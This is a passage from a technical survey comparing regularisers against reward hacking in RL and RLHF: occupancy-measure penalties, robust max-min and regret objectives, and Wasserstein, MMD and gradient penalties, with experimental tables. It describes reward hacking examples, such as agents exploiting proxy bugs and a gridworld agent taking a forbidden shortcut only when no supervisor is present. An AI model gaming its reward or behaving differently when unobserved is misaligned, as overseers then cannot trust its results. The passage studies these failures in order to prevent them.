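To penalise KL instead, the algorithm subtracts λ·d. The exponential in the chi-squared version magnifies errors in the discriminator's score, so the researchers clip the penalty and drop the top and bottom 1% of values when they estimate χ². Clipping keeps training stable but weakens the penalty where the ratio is largest.

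### Results in five environments

Besides the glucose and traffic simulators, the experiments used a pandemic simulator, a small gridworld and a chat model. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, which makes every tomato look watered. The chat model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained against a 70-million-parameter reward model, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the true reward.

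They trained each method with five random seeds at a range of coefficients. The table gives the median true reward at the best coefficient (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chat | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
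| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The glucose results match the theory well. Neither action penalty improves on the base policy at any coefficient, while the state-action chi-squared penalty closes about 86% of the gap between the base policy and one trained on the true reward. Most of this improvement comes from comparing occupancies rather than actions. Switching from action KL to state-action KL gains 24.5, and switching again to chi-squared gains only 1.3 more. The choice of divergence matters more in the tomato world, where state-action KL reaches 6.86 and chi-squared reaches 9.17.

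The advantage is smaller elsewhere. In the traffic simulator, penalising actions works almost as well as penalising state-action pairs, and the chi-squared penalty on states alone is clearly worse than either action penalty. In the pandemic simulator, even the best method closes only about a fifth of the gap.

In the chat experiment, the medians were 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.07 and 0.27. The difference is within the noise, so it does not show that chi-squared is better. There is stronger evidence that chi-squared is more reliable. It improved on the base policy at every coefficient tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, whereas KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. When a language model judged the best settings against the base policy, the five chi-squared runs had win rates of 52% to 54%. The KL runs ranged from 12% to 54% because one had hacked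 the reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficients using the true reward, which designers cannot do in practice. In the four simulated worlds, the best coefficient for the state-action chi-squared penalty was at most a fifth of σ_U. The formula for λ gives a value that low only if r is about 0.98 or higher. Too large a coefficient can also do harm. With λ equal to σ_U in the glucose simulator, the exact optimum is the base policy, at −72.6, but training ended at −113.3, probably because of errors in the estimated penalty or unstable training.

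### Optimising against the worst correlated reward

ORPO maximises a lower bound on the true reward, but a tighter bound is possible from the same information. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and look for the policy that does best against the worst of them. They find this worst case exactly. Write e for the gain in proxy reward divided by σ_U. The policy then maximises

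r·e − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − e²)

The formula comes from splitting the reward into two terms. After rescaling, any reward whose correlation with the proxy is r equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The proxy term contributes r·e whatever the remainder is. Even the worst remainder can reduce the reward only through the part of the policy's shift that does not follow the proxy, which has size √(χ² − e²).

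Unlike ORPO, the method subtracts e² from χ², so a policy is not penalised for moving in exact proportion to the proxy reward. Its coefficient relative to the proxy reward is also larger, at √(1 − r²)/r instead of √(1 − r²). At r = 0.3, the method's coefficient is 3.2 and ORPO's is 0.95.

With the correct r in the three-answer example, this max-min objective selects the best chi-squared policy from the previous section, whose true reward and guarantee are both 0.45. ORPO's objective gave a true reward of 0.42 and a guarantee of 0.28. However, the max-min objective depends just as much on a correct r. If designers assume that r is 0.9, it too always chooses the hack.

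Liu and colleagues also found that the original ORPO code updated the discriminator too few times per round. In the traffic simulator, the discriminator's loss stayed near its initial value of 1.4, about the same as the loss of a discriminator that cannot tell the two policies apart (2·log 2, or 1.39). Liu and colleagues' own method made 200 passes through the data per round, and its discriminator's loss fell below 0.2. Retraining ORPO with a better discriminator halved the time its policy spent on states and actions that the base policy never produced. Laidlaw and colleagues had checked their discriminator only in the glucose simulator, where it was accurate.

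The next table compares the max-min method with the original ORPO in the same five environments. The worst-case columns give the lowest average reward that any r-correlated reward function could assign to the policy, in standard deviations, with the base policy at 0. These figures exclude states and actions that the base policy never produces.

| Environment | True reward: base | ORPO | Max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Max-min |
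|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chat | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min method had a better worst case than ORPO in all five environments, as expected, since it optimises for the worst case. It also improved the true reward in all five, while ORPO made it worse in the pandemic simulator. However, the max-min method's extra caution led to a lower true reward than ORPO's in traffic, tomatoes and chat.

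Every worst-case value in the table is negative, although the base policy scores 0. An exact optimiser of the max-min objective would score at least 0, so training fell far short of the optimum. At r = 0.3, a value of −268 in the traffic simulator implies a χ² of about 80,000. The policies improved the true reward, but the guarantee does not explain the improvement, because it does not show that any of them is better than the base policy.

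The results for different values of r support the same conclusion. In the traffic simulator, a policy trained with r = 0.3 had a worst-case result of −22 when evaluated at r = 0.9. A policy trained with r = 0.9 should do at least as well in that evaluation, but it scored about −9,300. Liu and colleagues chose r for each environment by the worst-case result, which at least does not require the true reward. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r, and recommend starting from a moderate value when designers know nothing about it.

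They also tested a version that treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars, and lets only the weights vary. This stronger assumption rules out many implausible rewards, and the worst case within that class rose above zero, to 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulator. When the true reward used a feature that training had left out, the values fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The worst-case weights also show designers which features of the reward a policy could exploit.

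### Testing whether any coefficient could work

All these methods assume that a suitable coefficient exists. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested that assumption in four gridworlds:

- In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but a cell that pays a false bonus draws it into pushing the box down.
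- In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present.
- In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every tomato look watered.
- In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch makes worthless rocks pay ten times as much as diamonds.

For each gridworld they trained three agents. The first learned in a version without the hack and served as the base policy. The second learned from the proxy and hacked it, and the third learned from the true reward. They made the agents' choices partly random, estimated occupancy measures from 1,000 runs, and checked whether any λ > 0 would give the true-reward agent a higher penalised score than both of the others. When the hacking agent has the highest proxy reward, such a λ exists if and only if the true-reward agent gains more proxy reward per unit of distance from the base policy than the hacking agent does.

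The table shows the percentage of ten random seeds for which a suitable λ existed. The softmax agents are more likely to choose actions with higher estimated value. The ε-greedy agents choose a random action 5% of the time and otherwise the one with the highest estimated value.

| Agents | Distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
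| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In more than half of the combinations, no seed had a suitable coefficient. The percentages overstate the chances of success, because different seeds may need different values of λ. A hack that yields a very high proxy reward and is close to the base policy is difficult to prevent with any penalty of this form.

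However, the test compares only three policies, and a fourth may maximise the penalised objective. The test can therefore be wrong in both directions, as the three-answer example shows. With √χ² as the distance, the policy that always gives the good answer gains 0.295 in proxy reward per unit of distance and the policy that always hacks gains 0.313, so no coefficient passes. Yet training with the recommended λ still raises the true reward from 0.094 to 0.42. With χ² as the distance, any coefficient between about 0.009 and 0.098 passes. This range includes 0.025 (β = 0.05 in the previous section), for which the optimal policy under the penalty has a true reward of −0.13.

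The outcome also depends on how the researchers made the agents random and on the base policy. In Absent Supervisor, switching from softmax to ε-greedy cut the success rate from 100% to 40% or 50%, with the same underlying networks. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato world, the base policy was trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added, so it was already close to good behaviour. The state-action chi-squared penalty raised the true reward there from 5.86 to 9.17. The base policies in the feasibility test had never seen the full environment, so they were probably further from the best behaviour.

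Opryshko and colleagues did not train ORPO in their gridworlds, so the table is evidence about the objective, not the algorithm. Their own method drops the penalty and screens each new experience by predicting whether learning from it would lead to worse behaviour, as judged by the agent's current estimate of reward. In the same four worlds, it performed about as well as training on the true reward. However, it needs initial data free of hacks, and in Tomato Watering it worked only when the researchers supplied a model of the world that was unaffected by the bucket.

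## Wasserstein distance and other integral probability metrics

Unlike an f-divergence, the Wasserstein distance takes account of how similar two responses are. Designers have to choose how to measure the distance between responses, and how well the regulariser protects against overoptimisation depends on that choice.

### Transport cost and its dual form

A *transport plan* turns the base policy into the trained one by specifying how much probability moves from each response to each other one. For each plan, multiply the probability in each move by the distance d between the two responses, and add up the results. W1 is the smallest such sum over all plans.

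In the three-answer example, KL-penalised training at β = 2 moves 12.15 percentage points of probability from the ordinary answer (O) to the hack (H) and 3.57 points from O to the good answer (G). If O and G are 1 unit apart and H is 20 units from both, W1 is 0.1215 × 20 + 0.0357 × 1 = 2.47. If H is instead 0.1 units from O and 1 unit from G, W1 for the same policy change is 0.048.

The definition of W1 as an integral probability metric is its *dual form*, which gives the same number without a plan:

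W1(π, π0) = max over g of E_π[g] − E_π0[g], where |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y

With the distant hack, the best g is the function equal to 0 for O, 1 for G and 20 for H.

The penalty β·W1 equals the worst-case effect of any reward error that changes by at most β per unit of distance. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) derives similar equivalences for reinforcement learning in general.

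### The three-answer example

Suppose training maximises E_π[U] − β·W1(π, π0). Choosing a policy together with its cheapest plan means choosing a destination for each bit of base probability. All the probability that starts at response x therefore goes to the response y with the highest value of

U(y) − β·d(x, y)

Probability moves from x to y only if the proxy reward rises by more than β per unit of distance. The table gives the results for the two positions of the hack.

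| Position of the hack | β | O | G | H | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 from O and G | above 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.094 |
| | 0.474 to 1 | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.994 |
| | 0.45 to 0.474 | 0% | 9.9% | 90.1% | −4.41 |
| | below 0.45 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −5 |
| 0.1 from O, 1 from G | above 100 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.094 |
| | 9 to 100 | 0% | 9.9% | 90.1% | −4.41 |
| | below 9 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −5 |

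With the distant hack, any β between about 0.5 and 1 gives a true reward of 0.994, compared with 0.94 for the best quantilizer. The good answer completely replaces the ordinary one, while the hack stays at its base probability. With the nearby hack, no β improves on the base policy. The rewards and base probabilities are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the hack's distance.

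The earlier L·W1 bound is consistent with these results. In the first case, the error rises by 15 over 20 units, so L is 0.75, and any β from 0.75 to 1 gives a guaranteed improvement. In the second case, L is 150, and with β set to 150 the policy does not move.

A hard limit on W1 has the same weakness. With the distant hack, a limit of 0.9 produces the policy with a true reward of 0.994. With the nearby hack, even a limit of 0.01 lets ten percentage points of probability move from the ordinary answer to the hack, which lowers the true reward to −0.41.

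If the hack is equally far from O and G, a suitable β exists only if that distance is more than 10, the hack's proxy reward. For the rarer hack with a proxy reward of 10,000, the distance would have to exceed 10,000. Its rarity does not help, because the rule does not depend on the base probability of the destination. A chi-squared penalty handled that hack well because it was so rare. A Wasserstein penalty would even allow a hack that the base policy never gives, whereas KL and chi-squared penalties rule it out.

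Many practical distances between texts also have a maximum. The cosine distance between two embeddings, for example, is at most 2, so a response that outscores all others by more than 2β receives all the probability.

### Whether reward errors are smooth

The L·W1 bound requires the reward error to change gradually between similar responses. Tests of reward models suggest that it often doesn't. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), the benchmark *reWordBench* (2025) applies 28 transformations to reward models' inputs, most designed to preserve meaning, and even minor edits cause large drops in accuracy. If an edit preserves meaning, the true reward should stay about the same, so any jump in the score is a jump in the error. A distance based on meaning would place the two versions close together, so L would have to be large.

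A reward model can also make a large error on text that is almost no distance from a correct answer. For example, a wrong digit in a drug dose barely changes the text but greatly changes the true reward, and the reward model may not detect it.

Distances measured in other spaces also miss some errors. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises drift in the internal representation of a specially trained reward model, and presents this as less restrictive than a KL penalty. The penalty can catch responses whose representations are unusual. However, if the reward model represents a good response and a flawed one identically, it gives them the same score, and its error then differs between two responses that are zero distance apart.

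### Wasserstein Policy Regularization

Na and colleagues built Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR), a Wasserstein penalty for training language models. WPR compares the two policies' next-token probabilities at each position in a response, because there are far too many possible responses to compare whole ones. The distance between two tokens is the Euclidean distance between their embeddings in the base model, which stay fixed during training.

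Finding the cheapest plan exactly is slow for a large vocabulary. WPR therefore uses a smoothed version, the *Sinkhorn distance*, which subtracts a small reward for spreading the plan over many moves:

min over plans P of Σ P(i, j)·d(i, j) − (1/λ)·entropy(P)

A larger λ means less smoothing, and the experiments used λ = 100. The best plan then has the form u(i)·exp(−λ·d(i, j))·v(j), where u and v are lists of positive numbers, one per token. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds them in these steps:

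1. Compute K(i, j) = exp(−λ·d(i, j)) for all pairs of tokens, and set every v(j) to 1.
2. Set each u(i) so that the plan's total for token i equals its probability under the trained policy.
3. Set each v(j) so that the plan's total for token j equals its probability under the base policy. This slightly disturbs the totals from step 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.

The number φ(i) = log u(i)/λ is the *dual variable* of token i and plays the role of g in the dual form. It is the slope of the distance: moving a little probability from token j to token i changes the distance by φ(i) − φ(j) per unit moved. WPR subtracts β·φ(i) from the reward whenever the model produces token i, so it works with the same reinforcement-learning algorithms as a KL penalty. (The paper prints φ with a minus sign, which contradicts its own derivation. The penalties it reports rise along with the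 KL penalty, as they should with the correct sign.)

Without smoothing, the penalties on two tokens can differ by at most β times the distance between them. So if training moves probability from "cat" to the nearby token "kitten", the extra penalty is small, however rare "kitten" was under the base policy. By contrast, the KL penalty on "kitten" grows with the logarithm of its likelihood ratio.

WPR takes two shortcuts to reduce computation. For each token, it stores distances only to the 512 nearest neighbours and treats all others as infinitely far away. It also keeps only the 128 most likely tokens under each policy, plus the token the model produced, and combines the rest into one entry. This leaves at most 258 entries at each position, and a training step takes only 2.5% longer than with a KL penalty.

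An earlier version estimated the distance with a *critic*, a neural network trained to find the best g in the dual form. Na and colleagues report that this version did not regularise the policy enough. One likely reason is that a suboptimal g underestimates the distance, so an imperfect critic makes the penalty too weak. The weak discriminators in the original ORPO code caused a similar problem.

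### Limits of the token-level penalty

WPR is an action-distribution penalty in the terms of the previous section. Adding up KL penalties over tokens gives the KL divergence between the distributions of whole responses, but Wasserstein penalties do not add up this way. Inserting "not" changes one token and can reverse the meaning of an answer. Words with opposite meanings tend to appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings may be close together.

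Using φ as a penalty is exact for the choice of the next token. The paper treats the remaining terms of the distance as a constant, but they depend on the tokens generated so far, so the penalty is an approximation over a whole response.

Smoothing also brings back exponential weighting. If we apply the smoothed penalty to whole responses, the probability that starts at x spreads over all responses y in proportion to exp(λ·(U(y)/β − d(x, y))), instead of moving to a single one. When λ is large, nearly all of it still goes to nearby high-scoring responses.

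### A comparison of seven divergences

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with each of seven penalties, on TL;DR summarisation and on Anthropic's dialogue dataset. For each penalty they tried eight coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.5 and reported the best model. The table shows each model's win rate against the base model and against the KL-trained model, as judged by GPT-4o. The last column gives the dialogue model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation.

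| Penalty | Summaries, against base | Summaries, against KL | Dialogue, against base | Dialogue, against KL | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 84.8% | – | 82.8% | – | 4.00 |
| Forward KL | 31.6% | 4.0% | 80.8% | 56.4% | 4.25 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 54.0% | 20.4% | 74.4% | 42.4% | 4.20 |
| α-divergence (α = 0.5) | 72.4% | 30.4% | 79.2% | 52.4% | 4.26 |
| Total variation | 36.4% | 5.2% | 74.8% | 37.6% | 4.07 |
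| Chi-squared | 90.4% | 54.0% | 79.6% | 34.4% | 4.14 |
| Wasserstein | 92.4% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 61.6% | 4.27 |

The Wasserstein penalty came first in every column. Each win rate comes from five rounds of 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points. The penalty's lead over KL is clear relative to that error, which doesn't include variation between training runs. Chi-squared narrowly beat KL on summaries but clearly lost to it on dialogue, which fits the mixed results of χPO.

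The f-divergences may have been at a disadvantage. The paper describes each one as a penalty of β·f(w)/w on the generated token, where w is the token's likelihood ratio. This penalty has the right average, but if the algorithm treats it as an ordinary reward, as it does the KL penalty, the policy can move in the wrong direction. Under total variation, a token whose probability has halved gets a penalty of 0.5β, while one whose probability has risen by half gets only 0.17β, so training makes the first token even less likely. The penalty should use the derivative f′(w), which differs from f(w)/w by a constant only for KL. WPR uses the correct derivative for the Wasserstein distance. Using f(w)/w could partly explain the very poor results for forward KL and total variation on summaries, which the researchers attribute to exploding probability ratios.

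The advantage over KL was smaller in the other models tested. The Wasserstein penalty won 53.2% of comparisons on summaries with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model and 56.0% on dialogue with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the model trained with the Wasserstein penalty solved 8.79% on the first attempt, compared with 8.32% for KL and 7.84% for the base model.

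It is less clear that the gains come from measuring similarity of meaning. On summaries, the Wasserstein and KL penalties had a correlation of 0.917 during training. After scaling, the Wasserstein penalty grew only 0.58 times as fast as the KL penalty, which makes it more lenient. Low penalties correlated only weakly with similarity of meaning, as measured by BERTScore, though the correlation was stronger for Wasserstein than for KL. It was 0.22 for Wasserstein and 0.17 for KL on summaries, and 0.17 and 0.02 on dialogue.

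Changes to the algorithm had these effects on the win rate over KL on summaries:

| Setting | Win rate over KL |
|---|---|
| default | 60.8% |
| cosine instead of Euclidean distance | 64.4% |
| 256 neighbours instead of 512 | 57.2% |
| 64 likely tokens instead of 128 | 52.8% |
| more smoothing (λ = 10) | 55.2% |
| 5 Sinkhorn iterations instead of 10 | 32.8% |
| 30 Sinkhorn iterations | 53.6% |

With too few iterations, the method fails because the dual variables have not settled. But 30 iterations produced worse summaries than 10, even though they should give a more accurate Wasserstein distance.

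The best coefficient was 0.05 for summaries and 0.0005 for dialogue. As a worst-case guarantee, the dialogue coefficient would cover only reward errors that change by at most 0.0005 per unit of embedding distance. The coefficients therefore worked well for training but were not safe bounds on the reward error.

The experiments also do not track the true reward as optimisation pressure grows, whereas Gao and colleagues did. They compare the best model found for each penalty, which a designer could not identify without a trusted judge. They do not include hacks that resemble normal text either. A penalty based on token embeddings would probably miss hacks like those in the Countdown experiments, which shared many tokens with honest programs.

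### Wasserstein-regularised best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling needs no training, so a Wasserstein penalty is easier to add. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, draw n responses and return the one with the highest value of

U(y) − β·(average distance from y to the n responses)

They prove that the average distance equals the Wasserstein distance between the sample and a policy that always returns y, because the only possible transport plan moves everything to y. At β = 0 the method is ordinary best-of-n. When β is large enough, the reward no longer affects the choice, and the method returns the most typical response, as in minimum Bayes risk decoding, a technique from machine translation.

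In the three-answer example with β = 1, averaging distances over the base policy gives the distant hack a score of 10 − 19.98 = −9.98, the ordinary answer −0.12 and the good answer 0.08. The method therefore returns the good answer whenever it draws one. The true reward is 0.94 at n = 27 and approaches 1 as n grows, whereas ordinary best-of-n peaks at 0.78 and then falls towards −5. With the nearby hack, the penalty doesn't change the ranking, so the results match ordinary best-of-n. However, the cap on the likelihood ratio, which WPR lacks, still limits the hack to at most 2.7% of answers at n = 27.

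A KL penalty works badly here because, for a policy that always returns y, the KL divergence is −log π0(y), which depends heavily on length and wording. For one question about Broadway actors, it ranged from 627 to 5,870 nats across 128 responses from the same model. Jinnai and colleagues point out that "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." are completely different outcomes under KL but nearly the same under a distance based on meaning. In their tests, the KL version of the method barely improved on best-of-n.

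The main experiments used 128 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and measured distance by the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. A stronger reward model, Eurus, supplied the gold score. The Wasserstein version beat best-of-n in most settings, and tuning β on as few as ten prompts was enough. It helped most when the proxy was weakly correlated with the gold score. When the two rewards had a rank correlation of 0.66, the best β was close to zero. Generating the responses took 134 seconds on a small GPU, and computing the distances added 2 seconds.

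*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) examines why the method works. It proves the worst-case interpretation for a version that returns responses at random from the best policy under the Wasserstein penalty, but the proof does not cover the original method, which always returns a single response. The paper also tests a much simpler rule that subtracts β divided by the response's length in tokens, which favours longer responses. The table shows win rates against ordinary best-of-n, judged by Eurus and averaged over five proxy reward models.

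| Method | AlpacaFarm | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, single response | 50.1% | 54.3% | 51.0% |
| Wasserstein, random version | 50.1% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| KL, single response | 39.8% | 46.6% | 35.7% |
| Length rule | 50.7% | 52.6% | 50.7% |
| Most typical response, no reward | 34.3% | 41.3% | 32.0% |

The version with the theoretical guarantee did no better than best-of-n. In eight of the 15 combinations of task and proxy, its tuned β was 0.001 or less, which almost removes the penalty. Ichihara and colleagues did not check whether the reward errors satisfied the smoothness condition in their theorem.

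Most of the gain for the single-response version came from two proxies on the harmlessness task, with win rates of 62.2% and 57.1%. Their rank correlations with the gold score were only 0.09 and 0.14. With the first proxy, a random response beat best-of-n 52.7% of the time, and the most typical response, chosen without using the reward, beat it 57.4% of the time. In the remaining 13 combinations, the Wasserstein version averaged 50.6% and the length rule 50.8%. A penalty based on meaning can compensate for a nearly useless proxy, but with better proxies it does little more than a crude length adjustment.

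### Total variation and maximum mean discrepancy

Total variation is the Wasserstein distance when every two distinct responses are 1 unit apart. Since all moves are the same distance, any probability that moves goes to the response with the highest proxy reward, as in Cohen and colleagues' theorem. In the three-answer example, the ordinary answer's probability moves to the hack when β is below 10, and the good answer's probability does too when β is below 9. No value of β increases the good answer's probability.

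*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is another integral probability metric. It relies on a *kernel* k, a function that measures how similar two outcomes are, and its class G contains functions that are smooth as judged by that kernel. It has a simple formula:

MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(y, z)] + E[k(z, z′)]

Here y and y′ are independent samples from the trained policy, and z and z′ are samples from the base policy. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Soft Behavior Regularization* (2021) notes, computing it requires only samples, not probabilities. It also needs no critic or transport plan.

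With common kernels, however, the MMD levels off as answers get farther apart. In the three-answer example with the distant hack, using the kernel k(x, y) = exp(−d(x, y)), moving a share m of probability from the ordinary answer to the good one gives an MMD of 1.12·m, and moving it to the hack gives 1.41·m. The hack is 20 times as far from the ordinary answer as the good one is and earns ten times as much proxy reward, but its penalty is only 1.26 times as large.

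Most experience with MMD as a penalty comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data and tends to overestimate the value of actions that the data do not cover. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared MMD, KL and Wasserstein penalties on four simulated robots and found none consistently better. The review *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that KL is not always ideal, since an agent should be able to learn a great deal from data with uniformly random actions. But *BRAC+* (2021) argues that KL is superior, because an MMD penalty can favour actions outside the data. The errors in these studies come from estimating values with too little data, so the studies provide little evidence about flaws in the reward itself.

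Research on overoptimisation has used MMD as a measuring tool. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran RLHF four consecutive times, with new preference data each time. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, small proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. At regular points in training, they standardised the proxy and gold scores on 2,000 held-out instructions and computed the MMD between the two distributions. Comparing distributions is useful because average scores can hide disagreement among the highest-scoring responses, which matter most for optimisation.

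The gap between average proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. In every round, the MMD fell at first, then rose as the policy moved far from the base policy. The rise was steepest in the first round. This measurement requires gold scores, so designers could use it to decide when to stop training only if they had a trusted judge.

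## Correcting the reward or the update instead

A distance penalty leaves the flawed reward as it is. In the three-answer example, the hack keeps the highest score under every penalty discussed so far, so training eventually returns to the hack as the penalty is weakened or the limit loosened. Wang and colleagues call the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far training can follow a flawed proxy but doesn't repair it.

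The KL penalty also slows useful learning, because it discourages every departure from the base policy, good or bad. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained an image generator to draw a requested number of objects. After 2,000 steps, its accuracy had risen from 28% to 77% without the penalty, but only to 56% with a coefficient of 0.01 and 41% with 0.04.

If designers could correct the hack's score to −5, they would need no penalty, because maximising the corrected reward would always select the good answer. But they can't tell from the proxy alone which scores are wrong. Methods that correct the reward or the update therefore need extra information, such as an estimate of the size of the errors, an assumption about the true reward or scores from other reward models.

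### Minimising the worst regret

Robust optimisation, like the max-min method for correlated rewards, chooses the policy that does best against the worst of a set of plausible reward functions. Usually "best" refers to *worst-case value*, the lowest average reward that any function in the set gives the policy. Wang and colleagues (May 2026) use *worst-case regret* instead. A policy's regret under a reward function r is the average reward of the best policy for r minus the policy's own, so they minimise

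max over plausible r of (max over ρ of E_ρ[r] − E_π[r])

where ρ ranges over all policies. They use a Wasserstein distance to define which rewards are plausible. Unlike the Wasserstein penalties in the previous section, it doesn't compare policies. It measures how far a probability distribution over reward functions is from certainty that the proxy is right. Only the average of such a distribution affects a policy's expected reward, so in the version that Wang and colleagues implement, the set has a simple form: for each prompt, the absolute changes to the proxy's scores may add up to at most a budget δ.

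Suppose response A has a proxy reward of 3, response B has 1, and δ is 4.

| Policy | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| always A | −1 | 2 |
| A 75%, B 25% | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| A 50%, B 50% | 0 | 3 |

For worst-case value, the most damaging error takes 4 points off whichever response the policy gives most often. The policy with the best worst-case value therefore gives both responses equally often, even though the proxy scores A higher, and this holds for every δ above 2. The policy that minimises worst-case regret still gives A more often. A reward function under which every response is poor lowers the value of all policies but causes little regret, because no other policy would have done much better.

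In the general solution, each response except the top-scoring one gets a probability of (U − t)/δ if its proxy reward U is above a threshold t, and zero otherwise. The top response gets the remaining probability. In the table, t is 0. As δ grows, the threshold falls and the policy approaches a uniform distribution over all possible responses, most of which are gibberish for a language model. With a stronger KL penalty, the policy approaches the base policy instead.

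Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, minimising regret gives at least as much true reward as maximising worst-case value. If the ranking is wrong, the result can reverse. In the three-answer example, the scores have a total error of 15. With a budget of δ = 15, the regret-minimising policy hacks 93% of the time, for a true reward of −4.6, while the value-maximising policy gives each answer a third of the time, for −1.33. The regret-minimising policy's true reward does not exceed −1.33 at any budget, whereas the base policy's is 0.094. The set of plausible rewards includes the true function, under which the hack is worth −5, but also functions under which it is worth 25, and the method does not account for how rare the hack was under the base policy.

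### The regret method in practice

To train a language model this way, Wang and colleagues sample 16 responses to each prompt and add a bonus to the responses' proxy rewards, leaving the rest of the GRPO algorithm unchanged. The bonus favours responses that score highly but have a low probability under the current policy, which keeps training from settling on a single response. It also favours newly discovered reward hacks, because they too score highly and have a low probability.

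The budget matters most. In the best-performing version, it grows in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. Wang and colleagues justify this with the KL bound on the average error, so the budget depends on the same assumption of thin-tailed errors as the KL penalty, even though the training objective has no KL penalty.

They tested the method on a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, using a proxy that agreed with a gold reward model on 85.7% of response pairs. The table shows each method's largest improvement in gold score over the initial policy, averaged over five seeds.

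| Method | Peak gold improvement | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard algorithm | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| Average of five reward models | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 29.1 |
| Worst-case regret, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 32.5 |

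The comparison between value and regret supports the theory, since both methods received the same information about the budget. The evidence for an advantage over ordinary training is weaker, because the simpler regret method did worse than PPO and GRPO, and Wang and colleagues chose the settings of the better regret method from a grid. They recommend tuning such settings with the gold model, which designers may not have. Every run used a KL coefficient of zero, so the experiment did not test whether the method beats a KL penalty.

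Results with other proxies suggest that the correction is more useful when the proxy is less accurate. The methods performed similarly with a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, because there was little error to correct. With a proxy that agreed on 73.6%, overoptimisation was more severe and the methods' gold scores differed more.

Wang and colleagues suggest setting the initial budget by scoring a small sample of the initial policy's responses with both reward models and measuring how much they disagree. If the sample contains no examples of the hack, this estimate could be close to zero. The same could happen when estimating a quantilizer's hidden cost.

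*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that outputs a distribution of possible rewards instead of one score. It uses that distribution to derive a reward adjusted for uncertainty, and keeps the ordinary KL penalty in the objective.

### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues (February 2026) leave the reward unchanged and alter the update. They try to keep training in regions where the proxy is accurate, however far these are from the base policy. Their method, *gradient regularisation*, maximises

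J − γ·‖∇J‖²

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is large where a small change in the parameters would change the proxy reward a lot. Penalising it favours *flat* maxima, around which the proxy reward barely changes.

The argument that flat maxima have more accurate rewards has three steps:

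1. Penalising the gradient leads training towards flat maxima.
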